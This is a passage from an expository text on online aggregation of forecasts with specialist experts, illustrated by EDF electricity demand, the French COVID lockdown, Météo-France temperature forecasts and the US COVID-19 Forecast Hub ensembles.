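EDF's researchers supplied 24 models, built on data from September 2002 to August 2007. Fifteen were versions of Eventail, EDF's operational software, which adds up the effects of season and weather and then corrects for the past week's errors. Eight were *generalised additive models*, which fit a smooth curve to each influence on demand, such as temperature, and add the curves together. The last model searched for similar days in the past and used no weather data.

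Three versions of Eventail and the similar-days model were active all year, so in practice they were generalists. The other twelve versions of Eventail were inactive in summer because they differed from the main ones only in how they handled heating. The additive models were inactive around public holidays, when the engineers knew in advance that these models would do badly. At least four models were always active, so the system never needed a fallback.

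The test ran from September 2007 to August 2008 and covered 320 days, or 15,360 half-hours. The table reports root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. "Tuned online" means the system ran many copies of a rule with different settings and always used the settings with the lowest loss so far.

| Method | Error (GW) |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.782 |
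| Equal weights for all awake models | 0.724 |
| Specialist rule, tuned online | 0.723 |
| Fixed share, tuned online | 0.658 |
| Specialist rule with gradient trick, tuned online | 0.640 |
| Fixed share with gradient trick, tuned online | 0.623 |
| Best fixed mixture, chosen in hindsight | 0.683 or 0.696 |
| Best sequence of single models with up to 50 switches, chosen in hindsight | 0.534 |
| Oracle that picks the best model for every half-hour | 0.223 |

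The best rule reduced the error of the equal-weight baseline by 14%, to about 1.1% of the median demand of 56 GW. It also beat the best fixed mixture. (The published article gives that mixture's error as 0.683 in its table of benchmarks and as 0.696 in the later discussion. For the Slovak data Devaine and colleagues estimated such figures by random search. If they did the same here, the two numbers may come from two searches, and the lower one is then closer to the true minimum. The best rule did better than either.)

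The plain specialist rule did not really improve on equal weights. Most of the improvement came from the gradient trick, which suggests that the models helped more because their errors cancelled out than because each was accurate on its own.

The oracle's 0.223 is not a realistic target, because the oracle chooses among up to 24 forecasts after seeing the answer, and one of them will often be close by luck. Still, the best rule closed only a fifth of the gap between equal weights and the oracle. A sequence with just 50 switches in 15,360 half-hours scored 0.534, which suggests that a gate with better timing could gain a good deal more.

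Very little of the success seems to be due to the guarantee. The theory recommended a learning rate of around one millionth, and at that rate the rules gave the same 0.724 as equal weights. For the specialist rule with the gradient trick, the best rate tried was about 20,000 times higher. The online tuning that found good rates has no guarantee of its own, as Devaine and colleagues acknowledge.

The bound is also very loose at this scale. Even if no model ever missed by more than 5 GW (L = 25), the bound for the plain rule would still allow the system an error of 0.93 GW, worse than equal weights, when a model that is always awake has an error of 0.782 GW. The theory suggested good rules, but the evidence that they work comes from the test.

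The test was also easier than forecasting a full year. Devaine and colleagues left out public holidays and the days next to them, the days when the clocks change, and the two weeks around Christmas. These are some of the hardest days to forecast, and the additive models would have been inactive on many of them. The test included no comparison with a system in which every model was active all year, so the results don't show how much the part-year schedule contributed.

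Gaillard and Goude repeated the exercise on EDF data from September 2011 to June 2012, with three very different models that all forecast throughout the period. The best single model had an error of 744 MW, and four aggregation rules had errors between 624 and 638 MW. A similar gain from only three models supports their view that variety among the models matters as much as the choice of rule. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Yannig Goude of EDF co-wrote both studies and most of the later work on breaks in French demand.

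### The Slovak test and the two kinds of misleading average

Devaine and colleagues ran a second test on data from EDF's Slovak subsidiary, using 35 models whose construction they knew nothing about. The task was to forecast demand between 11:00 and 12:00 on each of 1,095 days from 2005 to 2007. Median demand in that hour was about 703 MW. Weighting the models equally gave an error of 31.1 MW, compared with 30.4 MW for the best single model and 29.2 MW for the best fixed mixture. Of the rules tuned online, plain fixed share did best, with an error of 27.8 MW, 11% lower than equal weighting.

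Here the gradient trick slightly raised fixed share's error, to 28.5, which contradicts the article's conclusion that the trick always helped. The trick did help the exponential-weights rule, a close relative of the specialist rule, in both countries.

A single specialist looks nearly as good as the mixtures in Slovakia and much worse in France, but both comparisons are somewhat misleading. For Slovakia, Devaine and colleagues also found, in hindsight, the best sequence of models that made a forecast every day and switched models at most ten times. Its error was 32.1, worse than the 30.4 of the best single model. This would be impossible if the single model had been active every day, since the sequence could have used it throughout. The good specialists must have been inactive on days when all the active models did badly, so their average errors left out those hard days.

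In France the pattern was reversed. The error of equal weighting was 0.724 when each half-hour counted equally, but 0.748 when half-hours with more models awake counted for more. The French specialists were therefore awake more often when demand was hard to forecast, so an operator who ranked models by average error would have underrated them, while overrating the Slovak specialists. Awake-round regret avoids both mistakes because it compares the system and the specialist on the same days.

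### Large errors

Devaine and colleagues split the French results by half-hour and looked at the spread of the errors to check that there were not a few very bad forecasts despite the good average. They compared two rules tuned online, both with the gradient trick, against the best single model and the best fixed mixture.

The exponential-weights rule did at least as well as the fixed mixture at every time of day. Fixed share was clearly better between noon and 21:00 but slightly worse between 6:00 and noon. The system sets its weights at noon, so they are up to a day old by the end of the next morning. This affects fixed share more because it relies more on recent losses. Devaine and colleagues suspect that an extra update around midnight would help.

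The errors of both rules were also more tightly bunched than those of the benchmarks at the median, 75% and 90% levels. Devaine and colleagues conclude that the best rules never make large errors compared with the best model or the best mixture. "Never" is too strong, because the 90% level doesn't show how large the worst tenth of errors are, and a blackout would presumably result from one of those. But the result does rule out the suspicion that the rules' good average came with frequent large errors.

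### When every model is wrong together

Freund and colleagues' bounds guarantee only that the system won't lose heavily when some fixed mixture of the specialists does well. No algorithm can avoid large losses in every case, they point out, because an opponent who picks the outcome after seeing the forecast can always pick a bad one. If every specialist is 3 GW too high, the system can also be 3 GW too high with no regret.

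A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest of the awake models' forecasts. Gaillard and Goude consider this a safeguard, since a mixture of good models can't go badly wrong. But if the forecasts are all too high or all too low, no choice of weights can match actual demand, and even an oracle could only pick the model with the smallest error.

This happened in France in March 2020, when the first COVID-19 lockdown closed businesses and demand dropped within days. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained models on data up to August 2019 and tracked their forecasts through the crisis. Nearly all the models overestimated demand at first. The table gives root mean square errors in megawatts.

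| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary additive model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Best adaptive model | not in use | 1,902 | 854 |
| "Every day is a Saturday" model | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Aggregation without the Saturday model | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| Aggregation with the Saturday model | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

The aggregation's error doubled in the first month, when the aggregation was slightly less accurate than its best member. That member was an additive model with a Kalman filter, which corrects the model's coefficients after every new observation. Obst and colleagues had set the filter to allow for a sudden change on the day the lockdown began.

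During the lockdown, the pattern of demand on every day of the week came to resemble a Saturday's, so Obst and colleagues added a copy of the ordinary additive model that treated every day as a Saturday. Its error of almost 4,000 MW was the worst in the table, but its forecasts were too low when the others were too high. Including it therefore brought the aggregate forecast closer to actual demand, and the aggregate's error for the first month fell by 19%. Once the adaptive models had caught up, the Saturday model made the aggregate forecast slightly worse.

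Obst and colleagues wrote after the event, so some of this may be hindsight. A forecaster on 16 March had less reason to think of Saturdays, although Italy had locked down a week earlier and its demand had changed in the same way. Obst and colleagues also tested a model that applied the changes in Italian demand to France. Over the first two days of the lockdown, its error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the ordinary additive model. By the second period it was far worse than the ordinary model, at 2,713 MW against 1,753 MW. Italian demand had recovered sooner, so this specialist was useful for perhaps a couple of weeks.

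In both cases, someone had to know that a lockdown had begun and activate the new models by hand. The case of a biased temperature forecast deals with the harder problem of deciding automatically when to activate a specialist.

### Getting outside the range of the forecasts

It would be better to have a model that errs on the other side in place before a crisis. R-universe's *Hierarchical Forecasting with Opera*, the guide to a software package for these rules, shows one way to prepare. It builds five models for each of twelve French regions and five for the country as a whole, each set to forecast a different level of demand. The lowest is built to be too high only 5% of the time, and the highest to be too low only 5% of the time. Actual demand is then likely to fall within their range, even after a shift.

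This aggregation had an average percentage error of 1.33% before the lockdown, 2.71% in the first month and 1.28% afterwards. Over the whole test, from January 2020 to April 2021, its error was 1.38%, against 1.58% for the day-ahead forecast of RTE, the French grid operator. The error still doubled in the first month, so a wide range of forecasts makes a correct one possible but does not ensure that the gate finds it. One variant in the guide, which forced all the regions to share the same weights, did better before the lockdown but badly during it, because the lockdown affected the regions differently and at different times.

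A second approach combines forecasts without restricting the result to a weighted average. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) adds sixteen "correction" models to seven forecasting models. Each correction model multiplies each of the seven forecasts by a coefficient, sums the results and adds a constant. It refits the coefficients and constant to past demand every day, giving older days less weight. The coefficients may be negative and need not add up to 1. If all seven forecasts are 3 GW too high, a constant of minus 3 GW removes the error, which no weighted average could do.

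The correction models differ in how fast they forget past data, from a memory of about 20 days to one that keeps everything. A short memory reacts quickly to a sudden change but picks up noise in stable periods. Nobody knows in advance which length will work best, so an aggregation rule weights all 23 models by their past performance, again giving credit for moving the forecast in the right direction. In hindsight, the best single memory length was about 1,000 days for the period before the lockdown and 44 days for the lockdown itself.

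The table gives root mean square errors in megawatts for daily demand from January 2019 to January 2021.

| Method | Before | First lockdown (56 days) | After | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation of the seven models | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| Aggregation of the seven and the corrections | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

The corrections reduced the error during the lockdown by more than half, even though the system received no lockdown dates or information about government policy. TabICL, a general model for tables of data, had a lockdown error of 2,943.6 MW, which fell to 1,132.6 MW when Wang and colleagues gave it an index of government restrictions. Correcting recent errors therefore worked about as well as adding data on the restrictions.

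Part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline, however. Wang and colleagues trained the seven models on data up to 2018 and never updated them, and a company that retrained its models regularly would have had less error to correct. Even with the corrections, the error during lockdown was 74% higher than before. The method learns from its past errors, so it can't help on the first day of a break.

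The corrections also need some variety in the forecasts. On two other datasets, where the models made almost the same errors, the corrections improved the result by less than 0.5%. They also let the combined forecast fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, which removes the safety feature that Gaillard and Goude valued. Wang and colleagues partly offset this by keeping the seven uncorrected forecasts in the pool, so that the rule can return to them if the corrections do badly.

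### A break with a different cause

French electricity demand dropped suddenly again in the autumn of 2022. Gas prices had risen steeply after the invasion of Ukraine, many French nuclear plants were out of service, and the government asked people to save energy. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) estimated that from 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023 demand was 10.6% below what temperature and the time of year would predict. An automatic search for sudden changes between 2018 and 2023 ranked this drop and the one during the first lockdown as the two largest, and the 2022 drop lasted much longer.

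Doumèche and colleagues gave the models a new kind of information, an index of how many people were at their workplaces, which they built from the mobile operator Orange's network. A Saturday model would not have been an obvious choice this time, because people were still working but went to the office less often. The table gives root mean square errors in gigawatts for a test period that included the energy-saving winter.

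| Method | Without phone data | With phone data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary additive model | 2.3 | 2.17 |
| Additive model with a dynamic Kalman filter | 1.4 | 1.20 |
| Aggregation of models | 1.4 | 1.16 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the phone data, which gave the models information that none of them had before and reduced the aggregation's error by about a sixth. The gate itself contributed little. The aggregation matched the best single model without the phone data and beat it by 0.04 GW with the data, but each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.07 GW.

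## Predicting when a biased temperature forecast will be right

Everyone in France knew when the lockdown began, so a forecaster could switch on a special model by hand. A weather service has no such signal for days when an unusually cold forecast will be right, so researchers at Météo-France, the French national weather service, tried to predict those days automatically.

*Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) combined eleven temperature forecasts using ordinary aggregation rules and found that the rules made almost no use of the forecasts that were right in extreme weather. *Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) trained a gate to decide when to use those forecasts.

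Six of the eleven forecasts come from three weather models, AROME, ARPEGE and IFS. Each model supplies its raw forecast and a version in which machine learning has corrected the model's usual errors at each weather station. The other five come from PEARP, a set of 35 parallel runs of ARPEGE that shows how uncertain the weather is. Another correction step turns these runs into five *quantiles*. The true temperature should fall below the 10% quantile only one time in ten, so as a forecast this quantile is usually too cold. The 30% quantile also leans cold, the 70% and 90% quantiles lean warm, and the 50% quantile is an ordinary middle forecast.

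It may seem odd to include forecasts that are wrong on purpose. Like the high and low models for French electricity demand, they widen the range that a weighted average can reach. Without the outer quantiles the true temperature was often outside that range, and with them it was nearly always inside. Variety also helps in a way that one can calculate exactly. For any set of weights,

(error of the system)² = weighted average of the models' squared errors − weighted average of their squared distances from the system's forecast.

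If a system gives equal weight to two forecasts, one 2°C too warm and the other 4°C too cold, its own forecast is 1°C too cold and its squared error is 1. The models' average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. Each model's forecast is 3°C from the system's, and subtracting the square of that distance gives the system's squared error, 10 − 9 = 1. The Saturday model reduced the lockdown error in the same way.

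### Why the extreme forecasts lose their weight

The best rule in Part I was *Bernstein online aggregation*. It scores each model by the difference between its loss that day and the weighted average loss of all the models, and it calculates a separate learning rate for each model as the data arrive. With the gradient trick, its root mean square error was 1.24°C, compared with 1.41°C for equal weights and 1.37°C for the best single model at each station, chosen in hindsight.

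In Chamonix, a town in the French Alps that Pfitzner and colleagues examined closely, the 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% quantiles quickly lost almost all their weight under every aggregation rule. As with the electricity rules, a long run of past losses takes a long time to overcome. Suppose that on a normal day a good model has a squared error of 2 and the 10% quantile has a squared error of 4. After 600 normal days, the quantile's total error is 1,200 higher. Then, in a cold spell, the quantile's error falls to 1 a day and the good model's rises to 16. The quantile makes up 15 a day, so under simple exponential weighting it needs 80 days to catch up, much longer than the cold spell lasts.

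One remedy is to drop old losses. For several years, Météo-France has run Bernstein aggregation with a window of the last 60 days. With that window, the quantile in the example would start only 120 behind and catch up in about a week, because each new day also pushes an old bad day out of the window. A week is still slow for a ten-day cold spell, and the short window makes the weights noisier. In Part I, the average error fell as the window grew longer, with a large improvement at about 360 days, when the window first covers the same season of the previous year. A 500-day window made the weights move faster than no window, but the quantiles still got little weight during a cold spell in Chamonix.

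The group also tried fixed share, which keeps every weight from getting too small. In *Temperature prediction with expert agregation*, Pfitzner, Mestre and colleagues (2022) combined it with Bernstein aggregation and a sliding window, and found better average forecasts without much loss of speed. But in an earlier version of Part II, fixed share had an error of 1.26°C, slightly higher than that of Bernstein aggregation. Pfitzner and colleagues argue that it suits long-lasting changes, whereas a biased temperature forecast is usually right for only a day or a few days.

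### A gate that predicts the system's error

The gate in Part II tries to predict the error of the aggregate forecast made without the four biased quantiles. If it predicts that this forecast will be more than 0.5°C too warm, it activates the 10% and 30% quantiles. If it predicts that the forecast will be more than 0.5°C too cold, it activates the 70% and 90% quantiles. Otherwise all four stay inactive. The remaining models are always active, so they serve as generalists and as the fallback.

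The predictions come from *gradient-boosted regression trees*. A regression tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs, such as whether the models' forecasts differ by more than 3°C, and gives a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees. The system retrains the trees every day on all past days, separately for each station and each *lead time*, the number of hours ahead being forecast.

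The gate's most intuitive input is an early check on the forecast. The weather models start from conditions at midnight, and the study's first forecast is for six hours later. By the time Météo-France aggregates the forecasts, it already knows the temperature at that hour. If the aggregate was 3°C too warm then, its forecast for two days later may be too warm as well. The gate receives this first observed temperature and its difference from the aggregate forecast and from each model's forecast.

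Several other inputs measure disagreement, including the spread of all the forecasts, the spread of the five quantiles, the distance from the mean forecast to the highest and lowest forecasts, and the gap between the aggregate and the average of the quantiles. The gate also compares the spread at a given hour with the spread over the whole run. A Kalman filter, the same kind of updating method that helped the French electricity models, supplies another temperature forecast and an estimate of its uncertainty.

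How much the early check helps depends on the place. In the earlier version of Part II, Pfitzner and colleagues measured how strongly each input moved the gate's prediction. For forecasts 48 hours ahead in Chamonix, a straight line based on the early error explained 64% of the variation in the early error's influence on the prediction. Across all stations and lead times, it explained about 6%. This is a good reason to train separate trees for each station, although doing so leaves each set of trees with little data.

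As under the specialist rule, a quantile is not penalized for days when it is inactive, so the hundreds of ordinary days on which nobody should have used the 10% quantile no longer count against it. It keeps a useful weight only if it does well on the days when the gate activates it.

This partly protects the system from a poor gate. Suppose the gate activates one cold specialist, which always forecasts 4°C below the ordinary models. On the days it is active, the ordinary models are 3°C too warm with probability p and exactly right otherwise, so their average squared error is 9p. Switching completely to the specialist would give an average squared error of p + 16(1 − p), which is lower only if p is greater than two thirds.

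With soft weighting, the best weight for the specialist is 0.75p, and the average squared error falls to 9p(1 − p). When p is 0.4, switching completely raises the error from 3.6 to 10, while a weight of 0.3 lowers it to 2.16, so the gate is useful even though it is wrong more often than right. But the aggregation rule has to find the right weight, and it can learn only from days when the specialist is awake.

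### What the bounds cover

Part II gives two bounds on regret. One compares the system with a fixed mixture of models that uses each model only when it is awake. This bound depends on the squared gap between a model's forecast and the system's, multiplied by the squared slope of the system's loss and summed over the days when that model was awake. It avoids a weakness of the specialist rule's bound in the electricity study, which grew with the total number of rounds even for a specialist that rarely woke.

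The other bound concerns the gate. It compares the system with a sequence that uses one awake model per day and may change model every day. Sort the days into three classes according to whether the aggregate was too cold, about right or too warm, and let n(j, k) be the number of days on which the gate predicted class j and the truth was class k. Let r(j, k) be the most by which the system's loss exceeded the sequence's loss on any of those days. Then

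regret ≤ Σ n(j, k) × r(j, k), summed over all nine combinations of j and k.

Six of the nine combinations are mistakes, and their counts are all zero if the gate is perfect. Each time the gate wrongly wakes a specialist or fails to wake one that was needed, one of these counts goes up. Pfitzner and colleagues assume that the worst day after a correct prediction is no worse than the worst day after a mistaken one. Under that assumption, the bound is lower when the gate makes fewer mistakes.

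This guarantee is much weaker than the ones for the aggregation rules. Those limit regret whatever happens, but this bound depends on how many mistakes the gate makes, which nothing limits and only a test can measure. The bound is also loose, because it counts every day in a combination as if its excess loss were as large as the worst day's. For example, 300 mistaken days with a worst excess loss of 9 would add up to 2,700 to the bound. Spread over the 1,253 days of the test, that is about 2.2 a day, more than the system's average squared error of about 1.5.

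### The test

The test covered 33 stations in France and 18 lead times from 6 to 84 hours, over 1,253 days from 30 March 2020 to 3 September 2023. A separate system ran for each of the 594 pairs of station and lead time. Besides root mean square error, Pfitzner and colleagues reported the 95% error quantile, the error size that the system exceeds only 5% of the time. The National Blend in the table is the United States weather service's method of correcting each model's recent bias and then averaging the models.

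| Method | Root mean square error (°C) | 95% error quantile (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.41 | 2.90 |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 1.37 | 2.80 |
| National Blend of Models | 1.31 | 2.64 |
| Bernstein aggregation, all models awake | 1.24 | 2.53 |
| Best fixed mixture, chosen in hindsight | 1.23 | 2.50 |
| Bernstein aggregation with the learned gate | 1.21 | 2.46 |

The gate lowered the root mean square error by 0.03°C, which reduced the average squared error by about 5%. This is modest compared with the 0.17°C improvement that Bernstein aggregation had already made over equal weights. But with the gate, the system was slightly more accurate than the best fixed mixture, which was not true of any rule in Part I.

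Root mean square error improved significantly in about 216 of the 594 station and lead-time pairs (36.4%), but the 95% error quantile did so in only about 35 (5.9%). Smaller improvements in that quantile may have gone undetected, because only about 63 of the 1,253 days at each pair lie beyond it. In Part I, Bernstein aggregation had a 95% quantile 0.11°C lower than the National Blend's, and the difference was not significant at any pair. The gate's significant gains in the 95% quantile are therefore probably fairly large ones at a few places.

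Part of the gain may come from the gate's extra information rather than from waking and sleeping the specialists. Bernstein aggregation uses only the forecasts and their past losses, while the gate also uses the first temperature of the day. A useful control would give the same inputs to the same trees, use them to predict the aggregate forecast's error, and subtract that error from the forecast. The specialists would be worth using if they beat this correction, or if they matched it and made fewer large errors. They may make fewer large errors, because a wrong correction could push the forecast outside the range of the models' forecasts.

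A further concern is that Pfitzner and colleagues chose the trees' settings and the threshold using data from 4 September 2023 to 3 February 2025, after the test period. They did this to keep the same test data as in Part I. They trained the trees only on days before each forecast, and the later data could affect only a few settings shared by all stations, so the advantage is probably small. Still, no forecaster in 2020 could have chosen settings this way, and a test on data from after February 2025 would be better evidence.

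The test period had also been used before. The earlier version of Part II applied a threshold of 2.5°C to the same 1,253 days. The gate left the root mean square error unchanged at 1.24°C and lowered the 95% quantile by just 0.01°C. Even if the researchers chose the new threshold using only the later data, they had already seen this test result when they decided to look for one.

### How good was the gate?

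Accuracy would be a misleading measure of the gate. With a threshold of 2.5°C, about 95% of days count as "about right", so a gate that always predicted "about right" would be correct about 95% of the time. Pfitzner and colleagues instead used the *Gerrity skill score*, which gives 0 to that gate and to random guessing, and 1 to a perfect gate.

With three classes, the score is the average of two simpler scores, one for days when the aggregate is too warm and one for days when it is too cold. Each is the share of those days that the gate catches minus the share of all other days on which it raises a false alarm. A gate that catches 48% of the too-warm days and raises a false alarm on 25% of the others has a too-warm score of 0.23.

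The actual gate scored 0.23 overall, which is better than chance but much closer to chance than to perfection. An earlier version, with a 2.5°C threshold, scored only 0.11 and caught 15% of the large warm errors and 12% of the large cold ones. Scores also varied widely between places. In the earlier version, the score reached 0.60 in Nice for forecasts 27 hours ahead but was −0.02, no better than a guess, in Nantes at 57 hours.

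Surprisingly, this weak gate improved an aggregate that was already very good. Soft weighting partly explains this, because the aggregation rule can give a specialist a small weight when its awakenings are unreliable. The skill score measures whether the gate detects anything, but it treats all errors in a class alike, so it doesn't measure how much the detections improve the forecast. A gate that misses many errors of 0.6°C but catches most errors of 4°C would have a low score and still remove a good deal of squared error.

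### Where the gate helped

The cold spell that motivated much of this work took place in Chamonix between 13 and 24 December 2021. Two days ahead, every forecast was too warm except the 10% and 30% quantiles. Ordinary Bernstein aggregation made repeated large errors because it gave most weight to the corrected AROME forecast, which had the best record. The system with the gate activated the two quantile forecasts and came much closer to the true temperatures. After 23 December the two systems gave nearly the same forecasts again.

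In the earlier version, the gate also improved forecasts for Chamonix outside those days. Over the whole test, it lowered the root mean square error of 48-hour-ahead forecasts from 1.68 to 1.54°C and the 95% error quantile from 3.53 to 3.06°C. The cold spell is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew about it while designing the method. In *Temperature Forecasting with Markov Expert Aggregations* (2024), Wintenberger, Pfitzner and Mestre had already used it as an example of what they wanted to forecast better.

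Near 0°C, even a small improvement can be valuable, since one degree may decide whether a road freezes. For this reason, Pfitzner and colleagues scored critical winter situations separately, and they report that the sleeping specialists helped there as well. An average over all seasons gives such days no extra weight.

Nearly two thirds of the pairs showed no significant change in root mean square error. In the earlier version, which gives more detail about individual stations, the gate tended not to help in Lyon and sometimes added noise. It helped more at night than during the day, most of all at 27 hours, and did worst at 57 and 84 hours. The largest gains were at Chamonix and Bourg-Saint-Maurice, both in the Alps, where the ordinary forecasts had more room for improvement.

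An operator can limit the damage with a second gate. The earlier version included one that ran both systems at each station and used whichever had the lower total loss so far. This reduced the root mean square error from 1.24 to 1.23°C and the 95% quantile from 2.52 to 2.51°C. A stricter variant used the specialists only where they had done better by a set margin. Almost no pair then had a worse 95% quantile than under ordinary aggregation, and at a few pairs the quantile improved by up to 0.5°C. But the scores over all stations were no better than without specialists, because at most stations this gate never used them.

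The extra computation is noticeable but probably manageable. Ordinary aggregation takes about a minute on Météo-France's supercomputer for some 2,500 stations and 32 lead times. The earlier gate took up to half an hour to produce all 1,253 forecasts for one pair of station and lead time, or roughly a second and a half per forecast. At that rate, daily forecasts for all 80,000 pairs would take about 32 hours of computing a day, which a supercomputer can divide among many processors. The daily retraining gets slower as the record grows.

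### Is the gate or the specialist to blame?

When the system makes a large error, either the gate activated the wrong models or it activated the right ones and they forecast poorly. To find out which problem adds more loss, Pfitzner and colleagues replaced the gate, and then the forecasts, with an oracle. The first test uses a perfect gate with the real quantile forecasts. The second keeps the real gate but sets the system's loss to zero on days when specialists are active, as if their forecasts were perfect.

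The perfect gate reduced the root mean square error from 1.21 to 1.08°C, and the perfect specialists reduced it to 0.89°C. Pfitzner and colleagues infer that better specialists would help more than a better gate.

This comparison is unfair, however. The perfect gate has to work with real forecasts, which are often a degree or two out, while the perfect specialists produce zero error whenever the gate wakes them, even when there is no reason to wake them. A gate that woke them every day would give this oracle an error of zero. A gate that flipped a coin each day would halve the squared error of ordinary aggregation, giving an error of 1.24/√2, or about 0.88°C, which is about what the trained gate scored under this oracle.

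The earlier version of the study shows how much depends on this choice.

| | Threshold 2.5°C (earlier version) | Threshold 0.5°C (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate skill | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Actual system | 1.24°C | 1.21°C |
| Perfect gate, real specialists | 1.08°C | 1.08°C |
| Real gate, zero loss when specialists are awake | 1.16°C | 0.89°C |

With the higher threshold, the perfect gate performed better, and Pfitzner and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the main improvement would come from predicting large errors better. The four quantile forecasts were the same in both versions, and the main change was presumably how often the gate used them. The zero-loss oracle removed about 12% of the system's squared error in the earlier version and about 46% in the later one. A lower threshold increases the number of days that the oracle treats as perfectly forecast, so the specialists appear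 to be a bigger problem even though they have not become any worse.

The perfect gate may also be underrated. It indicates whether the aggregate will be too warm by more than 0.5°C, but not by how much, so it wakes the same cold pair for an error of 0.6°C as for one of 6°C. The aggregation rule gives the pair a weight based on its past awakenings. A gate that also predicted the size of the error could give the specialists a small weight in the first case and a large one in the second. The earlier version suggests a similar approach for future work, where a specialist could be partly awake, depending on how well it is likely to do.

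A fairer way to divide the blame between the gate and the specialists would be to improve each by a plausibly achievable amount. For the gate, that might mean correcting a random tenth of its mistakes. For the specialists, it might mean reducing their errors by a tenth on the days when they are active, while leaving unchanged the error added by activating them on the wrong days. The two gains would still not add up to the total possible improvement, because a better gate makes good specialists more valuable and vice versa. But Météo-France could use them to judge where the next month of work is likely to help, which it cannot do with the present oracles.

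## Learned trust against equal treatment in COVID-19 forecasting

Météo-France combines the same eleven forecasts every day and has years of errors to learn from. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub instead combined weekly forecasts from independent teams, which joined, left and changed their models as they liked, and at the start it had no record of how accurate any of them were. It could try to learn which teams to trust or treat them all equally.

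The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 with a research lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The teams forecast reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Each week the Hub combined their forecasts into one, called an *ensemble*, which the CDC used in its public statements. The models' accuracy varied so much with the phase of the epidemic that many were specialists in practice, although none was labelled as one and nobody had named the conditions that suited them.

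### Scoring a range of outcomes

The teams had to show how uncertain they were, so they gave each forecast as a set of quantiles, 23 for deaths and 7 for cases. Two quantiles form the ends of an interval. For example, the 50% interval runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile and should contain the true number half the time.

To score such forecasts the Hub used the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, the interval score is

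IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

Lower is better. If a team's 50% interval is 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the score is 20 for the width plus 4 × 10 for the miss, or 60. The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median forecast m, where y is the outcome:

WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] / (K + ½).

A forecast with a median of 50 and only that interval has a WIS of (½ × 20 + ¼ × 60) / 1.5 = 16.7. The table compares this forecast with a more cautious one that has the same median.

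| 50% interval | WIS if 30 people die | WIS if 50 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 25 to 75 | 15.0 | 8.3 |

The narrow interval scores much better when the median is right and somewhat worse when the median is far off. The WIS is a *proper* score, which means a team gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes. If a team gives only a median, the WIS is the size of the median's error.

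A different score could lead a gate to trust a different model. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on about 60 with a narrower one centred on about 80, when the true count is 190. The second forecast has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer. The first is slightly better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability.

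Teams also skipped weeks and states, so their raw averages cover different forecasts. The Hub therefore compared each pair of models only on the forecasts both had made, much as awake-round regret does, and combined the ratios of their scores into a *relative WIS*. A baseline model, which predicts that next week's number will equal this week's, has a relative WIS of 1.

### The ensemble and its members

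*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models, including the ensemble and the baseline, on their forecasts of COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble was the unweighted mean of all eligible forecasts at each quantile for its first few weeks, and the unweighted median after that. The table shows some of the results.

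| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 0.72 | 82% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1.05 | 63% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble ranked first and was the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 locations. It ranked in the top half of the models on more than 75% of its forecasts, but it produced the best forecast less often than any other model. Every model, including the weak ones, produced the best forecast for some place and time.

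The ensemble's lead over its two strongest members was small. Anyone who had relied on UMass-MechBayes from the start would have done nearly as well, but in April 2020 nobody had the scores to justify that choice.

The ensemble was also least reliable during waves, when health officials most needed it. It tended to forecast too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as the wave fell. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes were inside its 95% prediction intervals.

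### Weights from twelve weeks of scores

Beating single models doesn't show that equal weighting is the best way to combine them. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the Hub could do better by learning from past scores. Every week their gate took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous twelve weeks and gave model m a weight proportional to

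exp(−θ × relative WIS of m).

The number θ controls how strongly the weights depend on each model's record. For three models with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, θ = 0 gives each a third of the weight, θ = 5 gives them 67%, 24% and 9%, and θ = 20 gives the first 98%. Each week, Ray and colleagues picked the θ that would have given the ensemble itself the lowest WIS over the training window. The weights have the same exponential form as those in the electricity rules, but without a regret guarantee.

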